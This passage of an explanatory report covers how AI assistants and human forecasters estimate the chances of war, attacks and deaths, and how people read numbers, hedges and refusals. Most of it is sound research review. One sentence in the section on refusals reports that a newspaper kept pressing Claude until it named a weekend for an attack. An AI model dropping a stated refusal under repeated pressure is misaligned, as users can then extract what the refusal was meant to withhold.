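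An event with no precedent has no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of making up a probability that AI will destroy humanity, after a safety researcher at Anthropic put it above 10%. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, compares such figures to the 1970s computer models that gave scientific authority to forecasts of overpopulation and collapse. Listeners can still learn from such a figure how worried the speaker is. But a good record of forecasting elections and missile tests is weak evidence that the same person can estimate the chance of human extinction.

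A probability can also be accurate but leave out most of what matters, such as how many people a war might kill. Suppose two regions each have a 5% chance of war. In the first, any war would kill 2,000 people, so the expected toll is 100. In the second, a war would have a 90% chance of killing 2,000 people and a 10% chance of killing ten million, so the expected toll is about 50,000. The risk theorist Nassim Taleb, who called the superforecasting research a "masquerade", has made a similar complaint. Tetlock and colleagues reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that one can train people to estimate probabilities and also warn about extreme risks. An assistant could do both by giving separate probabilities for more than 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million deaths, although the last would be very hard to check.

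### Do ranges help?

For a single decision, a range often adds little. Friedman and colleagues note that if a probability is equally likely to be anywhere within a range, its expected value is the midpoint. A family that would leave at 5% should leave whether the assistant gives a probability of 8% or 6–10%.

Giving a range matters more when a forecast covers many years. A steady 5% annual chance of war means about a 71% chance of at least one war over 24 years. If the annual chance is instead equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the chance for next year is still 5%, but the chance over 24 years is only about 56%, because there is a 50% chance that war is rare. A user who heard only "5%" would overestimate the long-run danger.

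Ranges can also hide the problem. An assistant that answers "between 1% and 50%" will rarely look wrong, but it will tell the family in Taipei almost nothing. A range is more useful if the assistant explains where it comes from. For nuclear use, it could say "about 1% a year counting from 1946, about 2% if you include 1945". The user can then see that the difference comes from whether 1945 is counted, and can decide for themselves whether to count it.

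## How accurate are language models on wars, attacks and deaths?

The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on general questions about the news. There is much less evidence on how well AI systems forecast violence, and some of it comes from old models. An assistant that gives a 5% chance of war next year may be a good forecaster in general, but nobody has measured how accurate it is on that kind of question.

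### Catching up with the superforecasters

In early 2024, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, by Halawi and colleagues, described a system that searched the news before answering. Its average Brier score was 0.179 (lower is better), against 0.149 for the crowds on forecasting sites. Later that year, *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* introduced ForecastBench, a continuing test on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, and reported that expert forecasters beat the best model.

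Models overtook the general public next. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the public's median forecast had fallen from second to 22nd on ForecastBench in a year. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, while superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better).

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

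ForecastBench now uses a scale on which 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess (Epoch AI). *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that on 11 August, Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6 on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

That one-point lead means little, because the human score comes from 39 superforecasters who made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The newer systems answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. The firm sells superforecasting, but the tournament data in the previous section support its point that people forecast better in teams. The Institute plans a new human round for autumn 2026.

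The scores also depend heavily on other people's forecasts. ForecastBench shows entrants a market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Dominus calculates that anyone who copied this price would score 70.9, and that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that. ForecastBench's own plain models typically scored 68.1 when given the price and 51.5, hardly better than guessing, without it.

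Many of the questions people ask an assistant, such as whether their own town will be attacked, have no prediction market price for it to copy. When there is a price, a user may not care whether a good estimate is original.

Metaculus runs a separate contest in which the bots can't see the forecasts of its professional team, the Pros. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest scores. In the table, zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better.

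| Season | Score of the top bots against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about four fifths of the probability that the Pros gave it, while −0.26 means they gave it almost the same probability. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

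On 20 August, a bot was in first place in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots, and AI systems held five of the top ten places (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). The contest was still running, and de Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.

The top systems are mostly specialized forecasting products. Alexander estimates that general assistants are about six months behind them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites a Metaculus estimate that the components these products add to a model are equivalent to nine months of progress. Metaculus also enters simple bots, most of which combine a standard model with a news search. These bots are closer to what someone gets from a chat app, and only one of them reached the top 20 in the spring.

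Few of these contest questions resemble "Will my city be attacked?" Metaculus's examples of typical questions include how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to go public. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five points of 0 or 100%, so traders are nearly sure of the answers before anyone submits a forecast.

### The record on violence

ForecastBench includes some conflict questions, which it generates from the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED), a record of violent incidents around the world. A typical question asks whether a country will have more battles over the coming month than its monthly average for the past year. In July, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard for questions generated from data, but that ranking combines conflict questions with questions about share prices, economic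 statistics and other data.

Dedicated early-warning systems have made this kind of forecast for years. The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (ViEWS), run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, predicts how many people will die in fighting in each country, month by month, up to three years ahead. ACLED's Conflict Alert System predicts the number of violent events up to six months ahead. Both rely heavily on data about recent violence, because a country with battles this month will probably have battles next month.

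This makes them much better at forecasting whether a war will continue than whether one will start. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2022) uses "hard problem" to mean forecasting an outbreak in a country with no recent conflict. Forecasting a war over Taiwan would be a hard problem in this sense, while forecasting another month of fighting in Sudan would not.

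Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison between ViEWS and the assistants people use in late 2026. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) comes closest. It compares two older models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, with a simple statistical formula. Each had to predict whether a country's conflict deaths would rise more than 30% above their recent level during a 30-day period. The test had 660 cases from 22 countries, and deaths rose that much in 132 (20%).

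Nemkova scored the forecasts by F1, which combines the share of predicted escalations that happened with the share of actual escalations that were predicted. A perfect score is 1. The formula used 11 facts about recent violence, such as the number of deaths and whether they were increasing, but not the country's identity. It scored 0.402, compared with 0.374 for Llama and 0.333 for GPT-4o, which is the same score as predicting an escalation every time.

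The models' errors varied with how much English-language coverage a country gets. In the seven countries with the least coverage for their level of violence, including Myanmar and South Sudan, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases and was right in only 53. In Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, which get the most coverage, GPT-4o never predicted escalation, so it missed all five escalations that happened, including the one in Israel in October 2023.

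Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into types instead of forecasting. The study's design partly explains this result, because the models received only a country's name and the dates. A person with no news about Myanmar would also have to rely mostly on its reputation.

In a second version of the test, Nemkova also gave the models the number of violent events in each of the previous three months. Despite the extra information, their scores got worse, to 0.252 for Llama and 0.168 for GPT-4o. The comparison with the formula was still not quite fair, because the formula used recent death counts and the question was about deaths.

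In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) tested whether asking a model to reconsider its forecast would improve it. They gave Llama detailed evidence on 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, including recent violence and the output of statistical models. Llama scored 0.278 without reflection and only 0.296 when asked to reflect in general terms.

In the most elaborate version, the model first named its main source of doubt, such as conflicting reports or thin evidence. A fixed rule then gave it a matching instruction, such as comparing the reports one by one. This raised the score to 0.379. Assigning the type of doubt at random gave a score of 0.338, so part of the gain may have come from varying the instructions. The differences between most versions were also too small to rule out chance.

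The improvement also looks smaller when judged by how often the alarms were right. The published scores imply that the plain model caught about 25 of the 65 escalations and that roughly 22% of its alarms were right. The best version caught about 44, and about 26% of its alarms were right. Escalation happened in 21% of all cases, so an alarm from either version was only weak evidence that a particular country was in more danger than usual.

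The reflection changed which cases the model flagged, but its probabilities were about as accurate as giving the base rate every time. After the researchers recalibrated the models' stated confidence, every version had a Brier score of 0.165 or 0.166. A forecaster who gave the base rate of 21% in every case would have scored 0.166.

### The Iran war as a test of newer models

Li and colleagues tested newer models on whether the United States would strike Iran and on other questions about the war. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions with checkable answers. At each moment, they gave the models up to about 120,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of earlier news.

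The models reasoned better about economics and logistics than about politics. After attacks on oil tankers, for example, Claude wrote that Iran didn't need to physically close the Strait of Hormuz, because shipping would stop if insurers canceled their policies. After Qatar halted gas production, GPT-5.4 predicted that Europe and Asia would bid against each other and that poorer buyers in South and Southeast Asia would run short first.

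The models' forecasts differed more on political choices. When asked whether Britain would join the war directly, Claude and GPT-5.4 cited Britain's absence from the first strikes and its withdrawal of ships from the Gulf. Gemini rated British involvement much more likely, citing calls from the opposition politician Nigel Farage and others to support the Americans. Gemini also predicted that Iran would abandon the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, while Claude's answer described a formal withdrawal as too damaging for Iran.

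This pattern is plausible, because gas shortages follow from quantities that newspapers report, while a government's next decision may depend on an unreported conversation. But the conclusion rests mainly on the researchers' reading of the answers. All 42 questions also concern one war, so a model that expected escalation throughout could have done well without much insight into any particular decision.

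### A weak forecaster can still help

An assistant that is less accurate than a crowd or a statistical model might still have information that the other source lacks. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested this on 4,974 questions, most of them from markets and forecasting crowds and some from data series such as ACLED's. The four models tested had downloadable weights and no access to search. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, but combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones gave results 3.35% better than the existing forecasts alone.

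An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a crowd estimates a 10% chance of fighting in each of 200 border disputes. A model gives 40% for half of them and 10% for the rest. Fighting breaks out in 16 of the first hundred and four of the second. The model correctly rated the first group as more dangerous but exaggerated the difference, so its Brier score is 0.117, worse than the crowd's 0.090. If a forecaster moves the crowd's estimates one fifth of the way towards the model's, the first group gets 16% and the adjusted forecast scores 0.088, slightly better than the crowd.

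Tiwari and colleagues use past questions to calculate the size of the best adjustment. The size depends on whether the crowd's forecasts tend to be too low when the model's are higher and too high when the model's are lower. If a model disagrees with the crowd often but at random, the best adjustment is zero.

The models helped most on questions where few people had traded or made forecasts. They helped about twice as much when they hadn't seen the existing forecast. An assistant asked about a well-followed crisis should therefore make its own estimate first, then check the markets and usually give a final estimate close to theirs.

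### Where the errors come from

Even a good forecaster of rare events raises many false alarms. Suppose an assistant assesses 10,000 pairs of countries in a year when wars start in 1% of them. If it flags 80% of the pairs that go to war and 5% of those that stay at peace, it will flag 80 pairs correctly and 495 wrongly, so only 14% of its alarms will precede a war. Even when the assistant finds the signs of war convincing, it should give a probability closer to 14% than to 80%.

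News coverage makes this harder because editors report threats and troop movements more often than quiet weeks. A search for "Will Iran be attacked?" mostly finds articles by people who think the question is worth asking. Gemini's answer about Britain may be an example of this, since politicians' demands for action got more coverage than the ships' departure.

Wars in poor countries often get little English-language coverage. Nemkova counted 0.29 English-language articles per violent event in Myanmar and 63.9 in Israel, more than 200 times as many. An assistant can miss a worsening war in Myanmar because there are so few articles about it in the languages the assistant searches.

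A language model can also misread the reports it finds. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tested how well small models classify violent events in Nigeria and Cameroon. One of them, Gemma 3 4B, labeled 18% of battles between armed groups as attacks on civilians. A model that makes this mistake will start its forecast from the wrong base rate, though larger models may do better.

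A model with outdated knowledge can give a probability for something that has already happened. Iran's Supreme Leader was killed at the start of the war, and his son Mojtaba Khamenei succeeded him. Without a search, a model whose training data ended in 2025 might still estimate the former leader's chance of dying this year. The estimate could be reasonable for a man of his age, so the user couldn't tell from it that he was already dead.

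Vague questions affect both the forecast and its score. Several of Li and colleagues' questions ask whether something "could" happen, such as whether attacks on tankers "could" cause significant swings in oil prices. A model might answer 95% to that question but 60% to whether the attacks will cause such swings, because almost anything could happen. The researchers marked an event as not having happened if it hadn't by the time of writing, at least a week later. A model that correctly expected an event in the third week could therefore be marked wrong.

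### When the answers leak

Researchers often test models on past events to avoid waiting years to see whether a war starts. In these backtests, the model may already have access to the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) describes several ways this happens.

Testing a model on past events can overstate its accuracy, most simply because the model may have read about the outcome during training. Telling it to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably work. Researchers can choose events that happened after its training ended, but if the model can search the web, it may find articles that were updated afterwards, or the search engine may rank an obscure warning highly because it turned out to be right.

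The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. If a researcher in December 2026 collects only questions that have already resolved, "Will these two countries go to war before 2030?" will be among them only if the countries went to war. A model that always predicts "yes" on questions with distant deadlines would therefore look very good at predicting wars.

Even a low rate of leaks can affect a backtest's result. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a system that narrowly beat the superforecasters in a backtest, with a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.111. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. If a system reads 20 results for each question and leaks are independent, 28% of questions will have at least one. Leaks probably cluster on the same questions, which would lower the share, but the system's lead was so small that a few leaked answers could explain it.

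Li and colleagues tried to prevent leaks by using a war that began after the models were trained. Yet one answer they quote, from the point labeled 28 February, discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment, which their timeline dates to 3 March. A likely explanation is that a news site updated an article after its publication date, although early reports may have named him. Live contests such as ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem because nobody knows the answers yet.

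### Predicting deaths

Hospitals have records of thousands of similar patients and soon learn what happened to them, which gives forecasts of illness a big advantage over forecasts of war. In *Health System-Scale Language Models Are All-Purpose Prediction Engines*, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on millions of clinical notes from New York hospitals. In about 95% of pairs made up of a patient who died in hospital and one who survived, the model had given the higher risk of death to the patient who died.

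This shows that the model ranks patients well, but its probabilities could still be wrong. If it divided every probability by ten, the ranking and the 95% would stay the same, but a patient with a 50% risk would be told 5%. The model was also specialized and read full hospital records, while someone who types "My mother has stage 4 pancreatic cancer" gives an assistant far less information.

General models can also make predictions from hospital records. *Large Language Model Capabilities in Perioperative Risk Prediction and Prognostication* (Chung and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo using information about patients before surgery. The model did well at predicting who would die in hospital, with an F1 score of 0.86, but poorly at predicting how many days patients would stay. Models may have similar trouble predicting how long a patient will live.

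Doctors find that question hard too. *Extent and Determinants of Error in Doctors' Prognoses in Terminally Ill Patients* (Christakis and Lamont, 2000) compared doctors' predictions for 468 hospice patients with how long the patients lived. Only 20% of the predictions were within 33% of the actual survival time, and 63% were too optimistic.

Part of this error is unavoidable, because patients with the same diagnosis die at very different times. If half of the patients with a disease die within 12 months, and the risk of death is the same every month, a quarter will die within five months and another quarter will live longer than two years. Even an assistant with perfect statistics might be unable to predict which group the user's mother will be in.

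For public figures, the medical approach works only if the danger is medical and the public knows about the illness. The killing of Iran's leader depended on a military decision, so his age and health were of almost no use in predicting it.

### Which questions merit a number?

An assistant can best justify giving a single number when there are many comparable cases, the period is short and recent data are available. The question "Will fighting in Sudan kill more people next month than this month?" meets all three conditions, but the assistant should start from an early-warning system or a simple count of recent deaths rather than its impression of Sudan. The risk of dying during a common operation also qualifies if the user supplies the patient's age and main illnesses.

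An assistant can also reasonably give a number for a crisis that many forecasters are following, such as the American buildup before the Iran war, because the assistant can check its estimate against prediction markets and tell the user if the two differ.

For a first war between two countries at peace, a wide range is more honest than a single number. For Taiwan, an assistant could say "between 1% and 10% for an invasion or full blockade in 2027" and explain that the low end comes from the base rate and the high end from current analysts' estimates. No study shows that a model can reliably narrow that range. An estimate of how long a seriously ill patient will live should also be a range, such as the period in which the middle half of similar patients die.

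Conditional forecasts probably need wider ranges still. Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Experts there still think AI systems are worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts. An assistant that gives 3% if talks continue and 12% if they collapse may be right that collapse is more dangerous, but nobody has shown that it can estimate the difference that precisely.

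Sometimes the assistant can't improve on the base rate. If a traveller asks about an attack near one hotel in one week, the assistant should give the city's usual rate, adjusted only for a specific public warning. For a war 30 years away, the historical frequency is almost the only evidence anyone has. For the man at number 12, about whom the assistant knows only his age, the most it could accurately give is the life-table figure for men his age.

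## What do people believe after a number, a hedge or a refusal?

If an assistant estimates a 25% chance of war and writes "25%", the user may believe that the chance is 25%. If it writes "unlikely", the user may believe that the chance is 5%, and if it declines to answer, the user may believe that someone is hiding the danger. Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasters lose by rounding their estimates to words, but they assumed that readers would interpret those words perfectly, which real readers don't do.

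### One phrase, many probabilities

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies told the government that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the phrase, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official asked him what odds it stood for. Kent said about 65%, but the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

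Kent's solution was a chart in which "almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "probably not" about 30% and "almost certainly not" about 7%. He listed "unlikely" as another way to write "probably not" and warned readers that it still meant a chance of about one in four, for example if analysts wrote that Castro was unlikely to try to shoot down an American spy plane. Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", resisted the chart. Their best argument was that many readers take only a general impression from a sentence, however carefully it is worded.

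Climate scientists had the same problem decades later. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines its phrases, so that "very unlikely" means a chance of at most 10%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested these phrases on people in 24 countries and found that readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Readers' interpretations were closer to the IPCC's definitions when the numerical range appeared beside the phrase.

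Another option is to define probability words the way people already use them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built word lists this way, and people understood them better than the official lists of the IPCC and of American and British intelligence. But an assistant's users usually haven't seen any list. Adding two words, as in "very unlikely (about 5%)", solves most of this problem.

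### Which numbers do chatbots attach to words?

A chatbot might use "likely" for an 80% chance while its reader assumes about 65%, according to *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026). The article summarizes research that first appeared two years earlier and tested models that are now old.

*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the probabilities that models assigned to 17 phrases, such as "likely", with those given by 123 people in a survey on social media. GPT-4 differed significantly from the people on 12 of the phrases. The median gap was 15 percentage points for "likely" and 10 for "unlikely", but zero for "about even" and "highly likely". GPT-4's median for "we doubt" also shifted by 40 points between English and Chinese prompts, although some of that may be due to translation.

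The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 could choose a suitable likelihood phrase for a set of data, which is closer to what an assistant does when it forecasts. One question listed the heights of 20 specimens, 12 of them below 99, and asked how likely the next was to be below 99. The model had to choose one of five phrases, ranging from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not". Its choices were better than chance but far from consistent.

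Newer models are closer to human usage. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions and compared their answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged 51% among the models and 37% among people.

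The models also gave higher numbers than people for "unlikely" and "likely", by an average of about five points. The researchers found weak evidence that the gap is wider for negative words such as "unlikely". If an assistant writes "an attack is unlikely" when its estimate is 22%, a reader might take it to mean 17% and feel safer than the estimate justifies. IPCC readers made the opposite mistake with "very unlikely", so an assistant can't fix the problem by always choosing a stronger or a weaker word.

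Putting a probability into words loses some information even if the reader attaches the same numbers to words as the model does. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked separately what number that phrase stood for. The second number differed from the first by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 15 points for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Always answering "50" would give an average error of 25 points. An error of 4.5 points hardly matters for an estimate of 60%, but for a 5% chance of war it would be almost as large as the estimate.

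These tests mostly show how models interpret words in isolation. A model that assigns 22% to "unlikely" might still use the word for an event it would give a 3% chance. Developers could reduce such mismatches by training models to choose hedges from a table of the probabilities people take them to mean. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its table from a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 common expressions.

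### When 20% becomes "no"

People misread numbers too. Before the 2016 American presidential election, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump about a 29% chance of winning. After he won, many people called the forecast wrong because they had read 29% as a prediction that he would lose.

Someone who rounds 20% down to "it will not happen" will be right four times out of five, so the habit is hard to notice. It becomes harmful when the stakes are high or the risks add up. A person who faces five independent dangers, each with a 20% chance, has a 67% chance of meeting at least one. The family in Taipei that should leave if the chance of war exceeds 5% might stay at 20% if they hear that number as "probably not".

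The experiments on chatbots don't measure how often users make this mistake. An assistant could guard against it by writing, "The chance is about 20%, or one in five. That is high for a war, and many people would prepare for it." This plausibly helps, and there is some evidence that people can quickly learn to handle uncertainty better. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments.

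### Do numbers make people overconfident?

A common objection to numbers is that they make a guess look scientific. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this with 407 national security officials, most of them military officers, and with a larger group online. Participants read about proposed actions such as a hostage rescue or a drone strike. Some saw the chances described in words such as "likely", and others saw percentages such as 65%. They rated their support for acting, and for waiting to gather more information, on seven-point scales.

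Readers who saw percentages were generally more cautious than those who saw words, whereas false confidence should have made them more willing to act. Among 199 officials who read one version of the hostage scenario, average support for the rescue was 4.52 with numbers and 5.33 with words, while support for waiting was 4.11 and 3.14 respectively. Online participants were also less willing to act when given numbers. In the main group of 208 officials, however, the overall drop in support was only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance.

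Part of the effect may come from how people interpreted the words. A reader who thinks "likely" means 75% has more reason to support a rescue than one who sees "65%". That would still be an argument for numbers, because the word would have led the first reader to overestimate the chance.

The effect of numbers is less clear for a family deciding whether to leave a city before an attack. In the experiment, acting was risky and waiting was cautious, but for this family waiting may be more dangerous than leaving. If numbers make people hesitate before doing anything, they could lead the family to stay.

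In a second experiment, participants estimated probabilities themselves. Using percentages made them more overconfident than using words did, especially if they were poor at the task. An assistant that asks "What do you think the chance is?" before answering might therefore get an overconfident estimate and then have to argue the user out of it.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments and one on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range, and others read that the true figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

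Average trust in the number was 4.52 with no stated uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. Only the verbal statement caused a statistically clear drop. It was also less informative than the range, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from using words and how much from being vague. An assistant that writes "this is very uncertain" is similarly vague.

In the second experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range hardly changed readers' sense of how uncertain the number was. If forecasts work the same way, a user may not see much difference between "3–10%" and "1–20%" unless the assistant explains it.

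These were facts about the present, and people may respond differently to forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study in which people expressed less trust in scientists after seeing a range for future COVID-19 deaths than after seeing a single number. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* covers research in which 25–49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took them as a sign of the opposite.

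Some loss of trust may be appropriate. If an assistant's estimate of the chance of war is rough, a user who trusts it slightly less after seeing the range understands it better.

### What hedges do to confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge whether models' answers to exam and trivia questions were correct. The researchers also measured each model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer. For a pair of answers, one correct and one incorrect, internal confidence was higher for the correct one 75–78% of the time. Participants, who saw only the model's normal explanation, rated the correct one higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

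Participants were less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence but did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A long answer about troop movements and history could therefore make "5%" seem better supported than it is.

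Small changes in wording can greatly change how many people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% on one that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% on one that began "I am certain it's". An assistant therefore has few phrases to choose from when users should give its answer only partial weight.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how hedges affect what people do. In the experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of the people had help from a fictional AI search engine that got half the questions wrong. For two groups, the researchers added hedges to a random half of the AI's answers.

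| Group | Gave the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Did their own web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% |

Only the first-person hedge clearly improved people's accuracy. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. The first-person hedge probably helped by making people check. It also made them less willing to use the system again, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid it.

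This benefit may not carry over to forecasts, because someone who doubts a forecast about war in 2027 can't look up the right answer, as they could for a question about a medicine. A hedge on a forecast is also ambiguous. "I'm not sure, but war is unlikely" could mean that the estimate is rough or that war is more likely than "unlikely" suggests.

More detailed signals of uncertainty can discourage people from checking an answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more often. Marking it on the relations within an answer led them to click fewer links and search less. If an assistant attaches a probability to every step of its reasoning about a war, users may take the numbers as proof that someone has already checked it.

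### What a refusal suggests

Nobody seems to have tested what people conclude when an assistant refuses to estimate the chance of a war or a death. A reasonable user's conclusion would depend on why they think the assistant refused.

The effect of a refusal on a user's beliefs depends on why they think the assistant refused. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that their city is in serious danger, and the assistant refuses to discuss it. If they believe it refuses all such questions, they should stay at 10%. If they think it refuses 80% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it isn't, they should move to 31%. If they think it usually refuses because a question is silly, and so refuses 20% of the time when the danger is real and 80% of the time when it isn't, they should drop to about 3%.

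A user may also conclude that nobody knows. That is roughly right for the exact date of a surprise attack, but wrong for a crisis for which forecasters publish daily estimates.

An assistant can limit these inferences by giving its reason for refusing and applying it consistently. A user who is told "I don't estimate when private individuals will die, whoever they are" learns nothing about the man at number 12. But if the assistant answered when the risk was low and refused when it was high, a user who got "1%" in January and a refusal in March could infer roughly what the refusal was meant to withhold, and would have good reason to be alarmed.

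Kim and colleagues provide the closest evidence on where people turn next. In the group that saw first-person hedges, people reported searching the web themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Almost everyone without an AI searched. After a refusal, many users would presumably search too, or try another assistant, a betting market or social media. Some would keep asking, as The Jerusalem Post did until Claude named a weekend. Because the news covers threats more than quiet weeks, users who look elsewhere may end up more worried but no better informed.

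### L'Aquila

False reassurance can do more harm than a refusal. In early 2009, a long series of small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, in central Italy. A local technician claimed he could predict a large earthquake from radon gas, and a magnitude 4.1 shock on 30 March frightened residents. The next day, a commission of scientists that advises the Italian government met in the city. According to the minutes, one of them said a major earthquake was unlikely in the short term but could not be ruled out.

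The public heard something different in a television interview recorded before the meeting. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, said that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, and he agreed with the interviewer that people could relax with a glass of wine. The reasoning was wrong because it would take about 2,000 shocks of magnitude 4.1 to release as much energy as one of magnitude 6.3, and a cluster of small earthquakes makes a large one somewhat more likely.

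On 6 April, an earthquake of about that size killed 309 people. De Bernardinis had treated a small but raised probability of a large earthquake as zero. An international commission later explained that such clusters can raise the probability a hundredfold or more, while usually leaving it below 1% a day.

Relatives of the dead testified that their families used to go outside after a tremor but stayed in bed that night because officials had reassured them. In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and cut his sentence to two years. The testimony is good evidence that the reassurance changed some people's behavior, but the witnesses gave it after a terrible loss, and nobody can know how many people would otherwise have slept outdoors.

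Suppose officials had instead put the chance of a destructive earthquake that week at one in 1,000, well above the usual level. If such an earthquake would kill about one resident in 250, each person's risk for the week was about one in 250,000. That would hardly justify evacuating the city. But a family in an old stone house faced a higher risk and might still have chosen to spend a night in the car after a strong tremor, which it had no reason to consider if it had heard "no danger".

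## Does a number help someone facing a risk of death?

Two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some people in London were deciding whether to leave because of the risk of a nuclear attack. One had bought supplies and worked out where to shelter, but couldn't tell whether the risk was 1%, high enough to justify leaving at once, or 0.001%, too low to worry about.

On 10 March, Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with a strong record in public competitions, published an estimate made with three outside forecasters. They put the chance that a Londoner would die in a nuclear explosion within a month at 24 in a million, and did not recommend leaving the city.

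### How the forecasters reached 24 in a million

They multiplied four probabilities, each of which assumes that the step before it has happened:

0.00067 × 0.18 × 0.25 × 0.78 ≈ 0.0000235

The result is 23.5 in a million, and the published figure of 24 presumably comes from unrounded inputs. Scoblic, a nuclear policy specialist who had worked on an arms control treaty for the US Senate, followed the same steps and got a figure about 15 times as high.

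| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO exchange nuclear fire within the month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| A nuclear weapon then hits London | 18% | 65% |
| A well-informed resident fails to get out beforehand | 25% | 70% |
| A resident who is still there dies | 78% | 78% |
| Chance of dying within the month | 24 in a million | 370 in a million |

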